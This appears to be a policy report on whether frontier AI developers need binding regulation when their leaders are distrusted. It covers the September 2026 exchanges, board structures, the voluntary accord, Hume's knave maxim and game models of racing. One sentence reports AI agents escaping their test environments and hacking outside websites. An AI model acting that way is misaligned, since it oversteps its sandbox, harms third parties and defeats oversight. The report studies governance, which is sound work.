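# Whether frontier AI developers need government regulation when their leaders have not earned trust

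## The question and what a reader needs to know first

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some laws set thresholds by computing power and revenue. California's covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and keeps its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union and a few US states have binding rules of this sort, but much of the restraint on developers is still self-governance, meaning limits that a company sets and enforces on itself.

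A few executives set those limits, and many lawmakers and campaigners think the executives have not earned the trust this requires. Should governments therefore bind the developers by law, and would they still need to if better people ran the companies?

### The exchange of September 2026

The dispute became public in September 2026. According to The Business Times' *The only guardrail AI needs is a ‘high IQ’ president, Trump says*, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on September 9, partly because the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking the industry to slow down. He proposed that every developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards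 and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and called on governments to require the same of its rivals.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about the pace and promised evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Amodei asked for binding rules that weekend. In their posts, Altman asked for government help with "international coordination" and Musk asked for nothing, so the common claim that the companies "asked for regulation" is a little loose. However, OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, which Khan (2026) reviewed in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier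 AI*.

Critics objected to the warnings coming from AI companies. "We can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself," said Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, in remarks reported by Common Dreams. Greer thought the warnings deserved attention and wanted Congress to act, but on the advice of independent experts and affected communities. Others asked what the companies stood to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and analysts told the Associated Press that a reputation for caution could help them with investors as well as politicians (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

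President Donald Trump rejected the request on September 14. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. CBS News could not establish which rules he meant (*Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

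Two weeks later Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as enough.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on a single day at the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits.

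### What self-governance consists of

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, and Anthropic and OpenAI have set up their boards in unusual ways. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh against profit. A group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect part of its board, but under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under a nonprofit foundation that appoints its directors. Outsiders have little power over either arrangement. Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets only shareholders with a sizeable stake sue over the public purpose, though state attorneys general supervise OpenAI's foundation as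 a charity. Google and Meta are ordinary listed companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can choose the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists safeguards that the company must add as its models reach certain thresholds of capability and risk. Developers also publish system cards, which report the capabilities and risks of a particular model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require both documents. The developer still sets the thresholds and can change them. California can fine a developer that fails to publish or follow its framework, but the statute lets the developer decide how strict the framework is.

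Voluntary commitments are promises to a government or the public that carry no legal penalty. The September accord is the most prominent, and it fits on one page. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories undertook to set up:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including controls against unintended hacking;
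- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Trump called the document "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The parties also did not create a common government-appointed auditor or agree on one method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner, at least until the signatories agree on the shared standards they promised to work out. The text also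 states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The last element is voluntary outside testing. Private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, work inside or alongside a company with its permission. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators since September. The company can withdraw this access. An evaluator who finds a problem can penalize the company only by publicizing it, and the contract may forbid that. Conrad Stosz, a former government evaluator, has asked how people embedded in a laboratory would keep their independence, according to Associated Press reporting cited in Voice of Sikkim's *AI Safety Regulation Debate Grows as OpenAI, Anthropic Seek Oversight*.

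The US government has a testing body, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which grew out of a 2023 initiative to support voluntary testing. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to ask how leadership and staff changes have affected the center's capacity and independence. A June 2026 executive order gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before release; the period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. A president acting alone can revoke such an order, as Trump did with his predecessor's order on AI.

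In the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, someone is accountable when others can see what they do, a competent body can make them justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost (2026) applies this account to AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. In Rost's assessment, the US Food and Drug Administration meets all three conditions for medical devices, since it can order changes to labels and withdraw a product from sale. Self-governance by AI developers provides a fair amount of visibility and some occasions for justification, but consequences come almost entirely from inside the company. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged the developers' voluntary commitments to have the weakest design, while calling them the mechanism "actually operative" for the most capable systems. The ratings are one analyst's, but the point about consequences does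 not depend on them.

### Three claims that people run together

In early December a Senate committee questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about a personal relationship that lawmakers feared could have let advanced chips reach China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said his actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" and why Congress had an obligation to pass laws, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

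Warren's statement contains three claims: that a leader has behaved badly, that nobody can rely on him in future, and that government should therefore regulate his industry. All three may be correct, but the first doesn't prove the second, and the second doesn't prove the third.

Past misconduct is evidence about future conduct, but its strength varies by case. The board may have replaced the person responsible. The lapse may have little to do with how the company tests its models, as is arguably true of Huang, whose company mainly sells chips. Sometimes a scandal improves a company's conduct for a while, because reporters and shareholders start to pay attention.

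Distrust of AI companies' leaders does not settle whether binding law is needed, because someone can thoroughly distrust a company and still prefer to leave it to the courts, its insurers or its customers. Vance is careful about regulating the developers because he suspects their motives. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Sacks told the developers to "stop pretending" that their motives were purely altruistic when they faced huge liability for a damaging cyberattack, and concluded that they should slow down by themselves if they were frightened. Greer has much the same opinion of the executives but wants Congress to act.

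Someone may also think well of the people in charge and still want them regulated by law, as Amodei does for an industry that includes his own company. So even a full account of the leaders' conduct, good or bad, would not fully settle whether regulation is needed.

### Honesty, competence and incentives

"They cannot be trusted" can mean that the leaders are dishonest, as when Trump accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". It can also mean that people doubt the competence of leaders they believe to be sincere. In the months before September, AI agents from leading laboratories escaped their test environments and hacked outside websites. The Associated Press counted such incidents as failures to design safe experiments, which can happen under an honest executive. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits, says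 that oversight gets harder as the models get more powerful, a concern about competence that applies to everyone in the field.

Incentives matter too, because even an honest and able chief executive has rivals who may release first and investors who want growth. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in a statement to MeriTalk for *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* that AI companies need stronger incentives to prevent harm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounts a January 2026 essay in which Amodei conceded something similar, listing AI companies themselves among the risks of AI because of their data centres, expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users.

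The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a leader lies, replacing the leader or having an auditor check their statements may solve the problem. Neither remedy will help much if nobody yet knows how to make the systems safe. And if commercial pressure is the cause, a successor of better character will face the same pressure.

All these doubts apply to governments too. House Speaker Mike Johnson questioned Congress's competence, saying it was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write the rules. Representative Ted Lieu answered that by this reasoning Congress could never legislate on medicine, energy or aeroplanes. Trump's reply to the executives relies on his own personal qualities, so he is also asking for trust, and his term ends in January 2029.

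### What "needed" means, and four answers

Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that most people agree the AI industry needs oversight, and that few trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. "Needs" can mean very little, so here regulation counts as needed only if it would do better than the realistic alternatives. A rule that would make the world better if everyone obeyed it still fails this test if lawsuits or existing state laws would achieve as much at less cost.

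This report should compare the accord, the safety frameworks, state and European law and the threat of liability, as they work in practice, with a statute that Congress could plausibly pass and an agency could plausibly enforce, after lobbying and delay. Idealising either the companies or the regulator would make the argument too easy to win. Current proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for stopping a system after a breach. Lawmakers have not agreed which of them to adopt, or whether federal rules should override those of the states. Any bill would probably also need Trump's support.

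Another alternative to regulation is to replace the current leaders with better-behaved ones. If that would produce the same safety, then regulation is not needed in this sense, even if the current leaders have behaved badly.

There are four positions in this debate. A person can hold more than one, since some are about the reason for a law and others are about its extent.

- Government should regulate because the leaders' conduct shows that they cannot police themselves, which is Warren's view.
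- Government should regulate whoever leads, as Amodei holds in asking for rules that would bind every frontier developer, his own company included.
- Government should leave the developers alone because governments fail too, a position close to that of Sacks, who warns of "regulatory capture", the bending of rules to serve established companies.
- Government should adopt limited rules, such as the compulsory audits of all frontier developers that Purser's institute supports.

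## The case that untrustworthy leaders make regulation necessary

Warren's argument about Huang skips some steps. A fuller version, applied to the frontier developers, runs like this:

1. The leaders of these companies hold power over other people's safety.
2. Their conduct gives reason to doubt that they will use that power well.
3. Nobody inside the companies can remove or overrule them.
4. So somebody outside the companies must be able to check them.

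### Who holds the argument, and on what grounds

Helen Toner served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In an interview published by WBOI as *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she said there is no settled science for developing advanced AI safely. Companies are therefore "kind of improvising" when they weigh signs that a new system is fine against signs that it is a problem, and each decides a little differently. Bad decisions may harm people who had no say in them.

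Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, applies the second premise to Sam Altman. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, written in spring 2026, he asked readers to imagine an OpenAI model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack, and whether they would want Altman to decide alone whether to release it. Marcus would not, and wants outside review of Altman's decisions. Greer of Fight for the Future distrusts the executives as a group, telling Common Dreams that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say."

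Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, also judge the group, partly from private dealings with it. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that as of 2025 the top executives do not seem "the kind of rule-abiding or honest people" one can feasibly make deals with. With low confidence, they make a partial exception for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the only leader they had seen consistently keep his word. Their judgment matters most for agreements like the September accord, which have no penalties and so depend on the leaders' trustworthiness.

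Altman rejects the charge. He testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought over the company's shift towards profit. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Former board members had questioned his honesty at the same trial. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) also reported testimony that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development.

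OpenAI provides the main evidence for the third premise, because its founders designed it to have a working internal check. A nonprofit board with a duty to the company's mission controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, in what Fortune (2026) calls his "short-lived ouster". Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone.

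Two of those directors, Toner and McCauley (2024), wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that they had joined cautiously optimistic about the company's structure but had come to believe from the experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI. They had lost the fight they were describing, so they are not neutral, but nobody disputes its outcome.

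Tasha McCauley testified at the same trial that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied dishonest behaviour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board meaningfully oversaw the business, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. Toner now puts less weight on individuals. In September 2026 she told her interviewer that trust "isn't just an OpenAI question", because all the leading companies are in a race.

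Yudkowsky and Soares say that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its investor Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. This complicates the third premise, because it means somebody can remove a leader, though probably for being too cautious. A more defensible version of the premise is that no check inside the company reliably acts on behalf of people outside it. That is nearly certain at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a voting majority, and less clear at Anthropic, which has independent trustees.

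The fourth step is the basis of a policy called "zero trust". The name comes from computer security, where a zero-trust network checks every user and device, including those inside it. In August 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of large technology companies, published *Zero Trust AI Governance* with two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and EPIC. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) presents the approach as "an antidote to self-regulation".

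Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, also distrusted the companies' own requests for regulation. She noted that OpenAI asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. In September 2026, experts and former government evaluators complained to the Associated Press that the companies appeared to want to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

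Some legislators reason from personal experience. At a Senate hearing where Toner testified, Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled that Altman had visited him and assured him that guardrails would prevent the dangers. Blumenthal said companies were now cutting corners, and he wanted "enforceable rules" (transcript in Hendrix, 2024).

### Supposing every man a knave

An older form of the argument does not require anyone to have misbehaved. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", meaning a person who pursues only private interest. Without such a design, people's liberties depend on the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume considered no security at all. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, published much the same conclusion about OpenAI: safeguards "cannot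 depend solely on the goodwill of those subject to them".

Hume found it strange that the maxim of presuming everyone a knave should be "true in politics" but "false in fact", and he explained it by the way groups behave. Concern for honour restrains people who act alone, but members of a party approve of whatever serves the party, so shame restrains them much less. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, put this in economic terms: if one member of a group of *n* people cheats, the cheat bears only about 1/*n* of the damage to the group's reputation. Shame could weaken in the same way at an AI company whose staff admire a colleague for releasing a model on time. But chief executives of AI companies are famous as individuals, so concern for their reputations may restrain them more than Hume's argument suggests.

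Alexander Hamilton took the maxim from Hume's essay. James Madison relied on the same suspicion in *Federalist 51*, his 1788 defence of the proposed US Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Since they are not, he argued, the Constitution should give each branch the means and motive to resist the others.

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, economists of the public choice school, defended the maxim in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). The school assumes that people pursue their own interests in politics as they do in markets. Their chapter *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* begins with a customer who hires a builder after checking his reputation, and who would not hire someone who seemed likely to cheat. The customer's lawyer still drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect the customer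 if he turns out to be one. This does not settle whether the contract is worth the lawyer's fee.

Brennan and Buchanan then argue that rules should assume behaviour somewhat worse than average. Suppose that half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and half charge the fair, competitive one. The best prediction is a price halfway between the two. But under their assumptions the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output, so a halfway price would cause only a quarter of the full monopoly loss. The average loss is half the full loss, because half the monopolists cause all of it and the rest cause none. Anyone who plans for the average monopolist therefore underestimates the harm by a factor of two.

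The argument depends on harm growing faster than misconduct does. That seems plausible for frontier AI, where one company's extra care cannot undo another company's catastrophe. The argument hardly needs its second premise, since it is enough that a leader might be untrustworthy and that outsiders cannot tell. Evidence of misconduct only makes it more likely that the leader is untrustworthy.

### An invented example

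As an invented example, suppose a company will cause harm of 100 under a bad leader and 20 under a good one, and the chance of a good leader is 0.7. Expected harm is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44. A rule that costs 10 and prevents 40% of the harm would save 17.6, for a net gain of 7.6.

| Chance of a good leader | Expected harm | Harm the rule prevents | Net gain after the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
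| 0 | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 24 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 44 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | −2 |

The rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks unless the chance of a good leader is above about 94%. Someone can therefore think a leader is probably good and still want the rule.

The result depends just as much on how well the rule works. If the chance of a good leader is 0.7, a rule must prevent at least about 23% of the harm to be worth adopting. Two people who distrust an executive equally can disagree about regulation because one expects the rule to prevent 40% of the harm and the other expects 15%. The example also assumes that the rule works equally well on good and bad leaders, though a bad one would presumably try harder to evade it.

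The chance that every leader is trustworthy also falls as the number of companies grows. If each of five leaders has an independent 0.9 probability of being trustworthy, the probability that all five are is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. In practice, these probabilities are not independent, because leaders face similar pressures and hire from the same small pool. If their failings tend to coincide, the chance that all five are trustworthy is higher than 0.59, but when one fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

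### Whether rules for knaves make more of them

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey (1997) objected in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* that laws which treat everybody as a potential cheat can destroy the goodwill that made most people behave well without them. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) describes two ways this happens. People who feel that a rule controls them stop relying on their own motives, because the rule makes those motives unnecessary. And people who feel that nobody acknowledges their good intentions lose self-esteem and some of their motivation. By this reasoning, a developer that now tests its models more thoroughly than any statute would demand might do only the legal minimum once it is regulated.

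Frey and his colleagues support the theory with data on tax evasion in Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, after adjustment for tax rates, income and other factors. In purely representative cantons, it was about 4 points above the average. The frequency of audits and the size of fines had no statistically significant effect. However, the study measures the effect of letting citizens vote on laws and does not compare trusting laws with suspicious ones, so it is stronger evidence that participation reduces evasion than that distrustful laws increase it.

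Samuel Bowles, an American economist, cites an experiment in Haifa in which six day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw it as something they could pay for. In a laboratory experiment, Bohnet, Frey and Huck found that people performed their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. Weak enforcement encouraged trustworthiness, while medium enforcement drove it out. If these findings carry over to companies, lawmakers should avoid rules that are strict enough to offend conscientious companies but too weak to deter the others.

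It is uncertain whether Frey's argument carries over to AI. Taxpayers, parents and experimental subjects act mostly for themselves, whereas an AI executive answers to investors, and commercial pressure may already have displaced much of the virtue that Frey wants to protect. Binding rules would hardly insult Anthropic, which has asked for them. In the invented example, the rule would do more harm than good only if it lowered the chance of a good leader from 0.7 to below about 0.54. Frey himself wants laws strict enough to deter exploitation. He objects mainly to how legislators write them, and he proposes letting the people under a rule help make it. For AI, that would mean letting the companies help write the law, which Speaker Johnson favours and Greer and West fear.

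The criminologist John Braithwaite (1998) argues that if a society builds distrust deeply enough into its institutions, people can safely trust one another in their daily dealings. An auditor who examines every company's accounts each year is not accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Similarly, compulsory evaluation of every frontier developer would imply less about any one executive than an investigation after a scandal would.

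Braithwaite and Ian Ayres also worked out how a regulator could enforce rules in this spirit. In their "enforcement pyramid", described in *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, officials begin with persuasion and appeals to social responsibility, and use coercion only as a last resort.

Regulators find it hard to balance persuasion and deterrence. In *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied mine safety in New South Wales, where a disaster and the political pressure that followed led inspectors to replace advice with tough deterrence. They concluded that the advisory approach had risked letting the industry capture its inspectors, but that deterrence could be equally counterproductive because it damaged the trust that inspectors and mines needed to work together. The balance is harder still for frontier AI, because a regulator that starts with persuasion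 needs time to see it fail, and a first serious accident might leave no time to change approach.

### Why the argument stops short of government

Even if all three premises are true, they support only an outside check, which need not be a government agency. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, blames "elite impunity", meaning that powerful Americans face no consequences for disasters, and wants civil and criminal liability as well as public rules.

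Toner's comments suggest that private checks need some help from government. Auditors whom a company admits voluntarily are "a little bit at the mercy of the company", she said, and legal protections would make them more likely to get the information they need. When her interviewer objected that the company would still be paying the auditors, she replied that government should at least certify them, and cited aviation and car safety as areas where such systems work well. This is a good argument for a fairly small public role, but it does not show that an agency should decide which models a company may release.

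The knave principle also applies to the regulator. Brennan and Buchanan insist that comparisons of institutions should assume the same human motives in each, so a person who supposes that Altman is a knave must suppose the same of the official who supervises him. Madison recognized this problem when he wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged "to control itself". Farrant and Paganelli argue that Buchanan never fully solved it, because his constitutional limits seem to need people who are not knaves to write and enforce them. On their reading, Hume's solution was to set knaves against one another. For AI developers, that would mean giving auditors, courts, officials and rival companies each some power to expose the others, and a reason to use it.

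Distrust of the present leaders is also very weak evidence about their successors. Brennan and Buchanan are pessimistic because they think positions of power tend to go to the people who want power most, just as a monopoly sold at auction goes to the bidder who plans to exploit it most. But they were writing about political office, and a board doesn't auction the job of chief executive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect investors would choose someone who kept the money flowing. Neither argument is evidence about any actual candidate, and a board embarrassed by a scandal might choose more carefully.

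In the invented example, a leader whom everyone knows to be bad causes harm of 100. Replacing that leader with someone who has a 0.7 chance of being good would reduce expected harm by 56, to 44, while keeping the leader and adopting the rule would reduce it by only 30. Dismissal is therefore the better remedy if anyone can carry it out, but the third premise is that no one can. The rule would still be worth adding after a dismissal, unless the board was more than about 94% sure that the successor was good.

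## The case that regulation is needed whoever leads

Many supporters of regulation would want a law even if every board found a chief executive it could trust, because they worry more about the pressures on leaders than about their characters. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody should entrust Amodei with so much power, but he agreed "absolutely" with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

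The argument from incentives is that a company can rush a dangerous model to market and keep the revenue, while most of the harm from an accident may fall on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call this an externality. A company that takes more care loses time, and perhaps customers and investors, to rivals that take less. It might slow down if it knew its rivals would too. But their promises to slow down are poor evidence if there is no penalty for breaking them, since a rival that meant to break its promise would make it just as readily.

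Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) thought the most likely reason was that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make established industries pay for more of their failures. The three, who then worked at OpenAI, expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and a disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

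### A game with two companies

An invented game shows how the incentives work. Two companies each choose whether to develop their next model carefully or fast, and each earns the following:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 8 | 3 |
| Company is fast | 10 | 5 |

By going fast, a company earns 10 instead of 8 if its rival is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival also goes fast. Each company therefore earns 2 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and earn 5 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the companies promise each other to be careful, each still gains 2 by breaking the promise.

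These leaders think only of their own companies. Suppose that outsiders suffer harm of 6 if at least one company goes fast, and that better leaders take over who count half of that harm, or 3, as a loss of their own. They count it whichever company caused it. The payoffs, as the new leaders see them, are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 8 | 0 |
| Company is fast | 7 | 2 |

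Mutual care and mutual haste are now both stable. A leader who is sure the rival will be careful gets 8 from care and 7 from speed, while one who is sure the rival will go fast gets 0 from care and 2 from speed. If a leader thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 8*p* and speed is worth 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 2. Care is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. Two well-meaning leaders who each give the other a 60% chance of being careful will both go fast.

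If going fast carries an expected penalty of 1, the value of speed falls to 5*p* + 1, and a leader needs only a 1/3 chance that the rival is careful to choose care. If the expected penalty is above 2, care is best whatever the rival does. The table shows how confident different leaders must be that a rival will be careful before they choose care themselves.

| Share of the public harm that the leader counts | No penalty | Expected penalty of 1 | Expected penalty above 2 |
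|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never careful | Never careful | Always careful |
| Half | 2/3 | 1/3 | Always careful |
| All | 1/3 | 1/6 | Always careful |

Better leaders thus change the problem from temptation to mutual assurance. Each wants to be careful if the other is, but needs good evidence that the other is being careful. Even leaders who count all of the public harm need some evidence. But a penalty above 2 works equally well on selfish and public-spirited leaders, so nobody has to find out which kind is in charge.

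The penalty also depends on verification. If only one offender in ten is fined, a fine of 10 is an expected penalty of 1. If outsiders could prove to each company that the other was careful, public-spirited leaders would need no penalty at all. This suggests that good leaders and trustworthy inspectors might be enough, provided that every company keeps letting the inspectors in.

With more companies, it is harder for a leader to be sure that every rival is careful. Suppose there are five companies, and one fast rival does as much damage as four. If the rivals choose independently, a leader must be about 90% sure that each one is careful to be 2/3 sure that all four are.

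The game also assumes that a second fast company adds nothing to the harm, which favours the case for regulation. If each fast company caused its own harm of 6, a leader who counted half of that harm would get 0 from care and −1 from speed when the rival was fast. Care would be best in every case, so better leaders would be enough. The truth is probably in between. One catastrophe might be as bad as two, but each company that hurries presumably makes a catastrophe more likely, so a single company's restraint should still do some good.

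### Models of the race

The best-known formal model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

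Each team also has a level of enmity, *e*, towards the others. At 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ set at 1, the formula gives:

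| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

This model represents the leaders' characters mainly by how hostile they are to one another. Halving that hostility makes a race between two teams safe, but a race between five, the number of main American developers, still has a 60% chance of disaster. The percentages mean little in themselves because the model assumes one winner and one decisive moment. The result is still a useful warning that better relations between leaders may help a great deal in a small field but much less in a crowded one.

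Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams and full enmity, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a leading team with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This seems to count against laws that make companies disclose their progress.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two profit-seeking companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable company gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Transparency makes restraint easier to sustain. If each company can hide its newest capabilities for some months, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

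The two models differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption looks more realistic, since frontier developers release one AI model after another. Disclosing safety practices rather than capabilities would also reassure a rival without revealing how close the race is.

Fudenberg and Koh's main result challenges the claim that only a law can slow the companies. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither company would want to leave. When the danger is moderate, both racing and restraint can be stable, much as in the game with public-spirited leaders. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and companies hold back purely to protect their own profits. Leaders who also cared about harm to the public would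 find restraint easier still. But each company would need to recognise the danger and see what the other was doing.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to estimate the value of a common rule. Three companies advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the transition in the model takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule limiting the share of computing power that each company may spend on capability research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Requiring each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without restricting its speed, would cut the risk only to about 54%.

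These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes AI scenarios, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard. It is more useful for comparing what happens when one company slows down with what happens when all of them do. In the model, if only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the public gets only part of the protection that a common rule would give. Gan also applied the model to the September accord and concluded that the accord would not slow the race, because it requires audits but doesn't reduce what each company gains from speed.

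There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This is weak evidence about companies, because volunteers in a game have no safety staff and no reputation to lose, but it suggests that the danger may come less from the leading company than from one trying to catch up.

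This argument assumes that being first is worth a lot, which Askell and colleagues admit may not be true. A company that comes later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that latecomers often do better. If the same is true in AI, going fast would earn less than 10 and the argument would be much weaker. AI companies clearly behave as if speed were valuable, but they could be wrong.

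### The companies' own version

People inside the companies have made this case for years. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It described self-regulation as an important first step that was unlikely to be enough, and called for safety standards, reports to regulators and some means of enforcing compliance, possibly licences.

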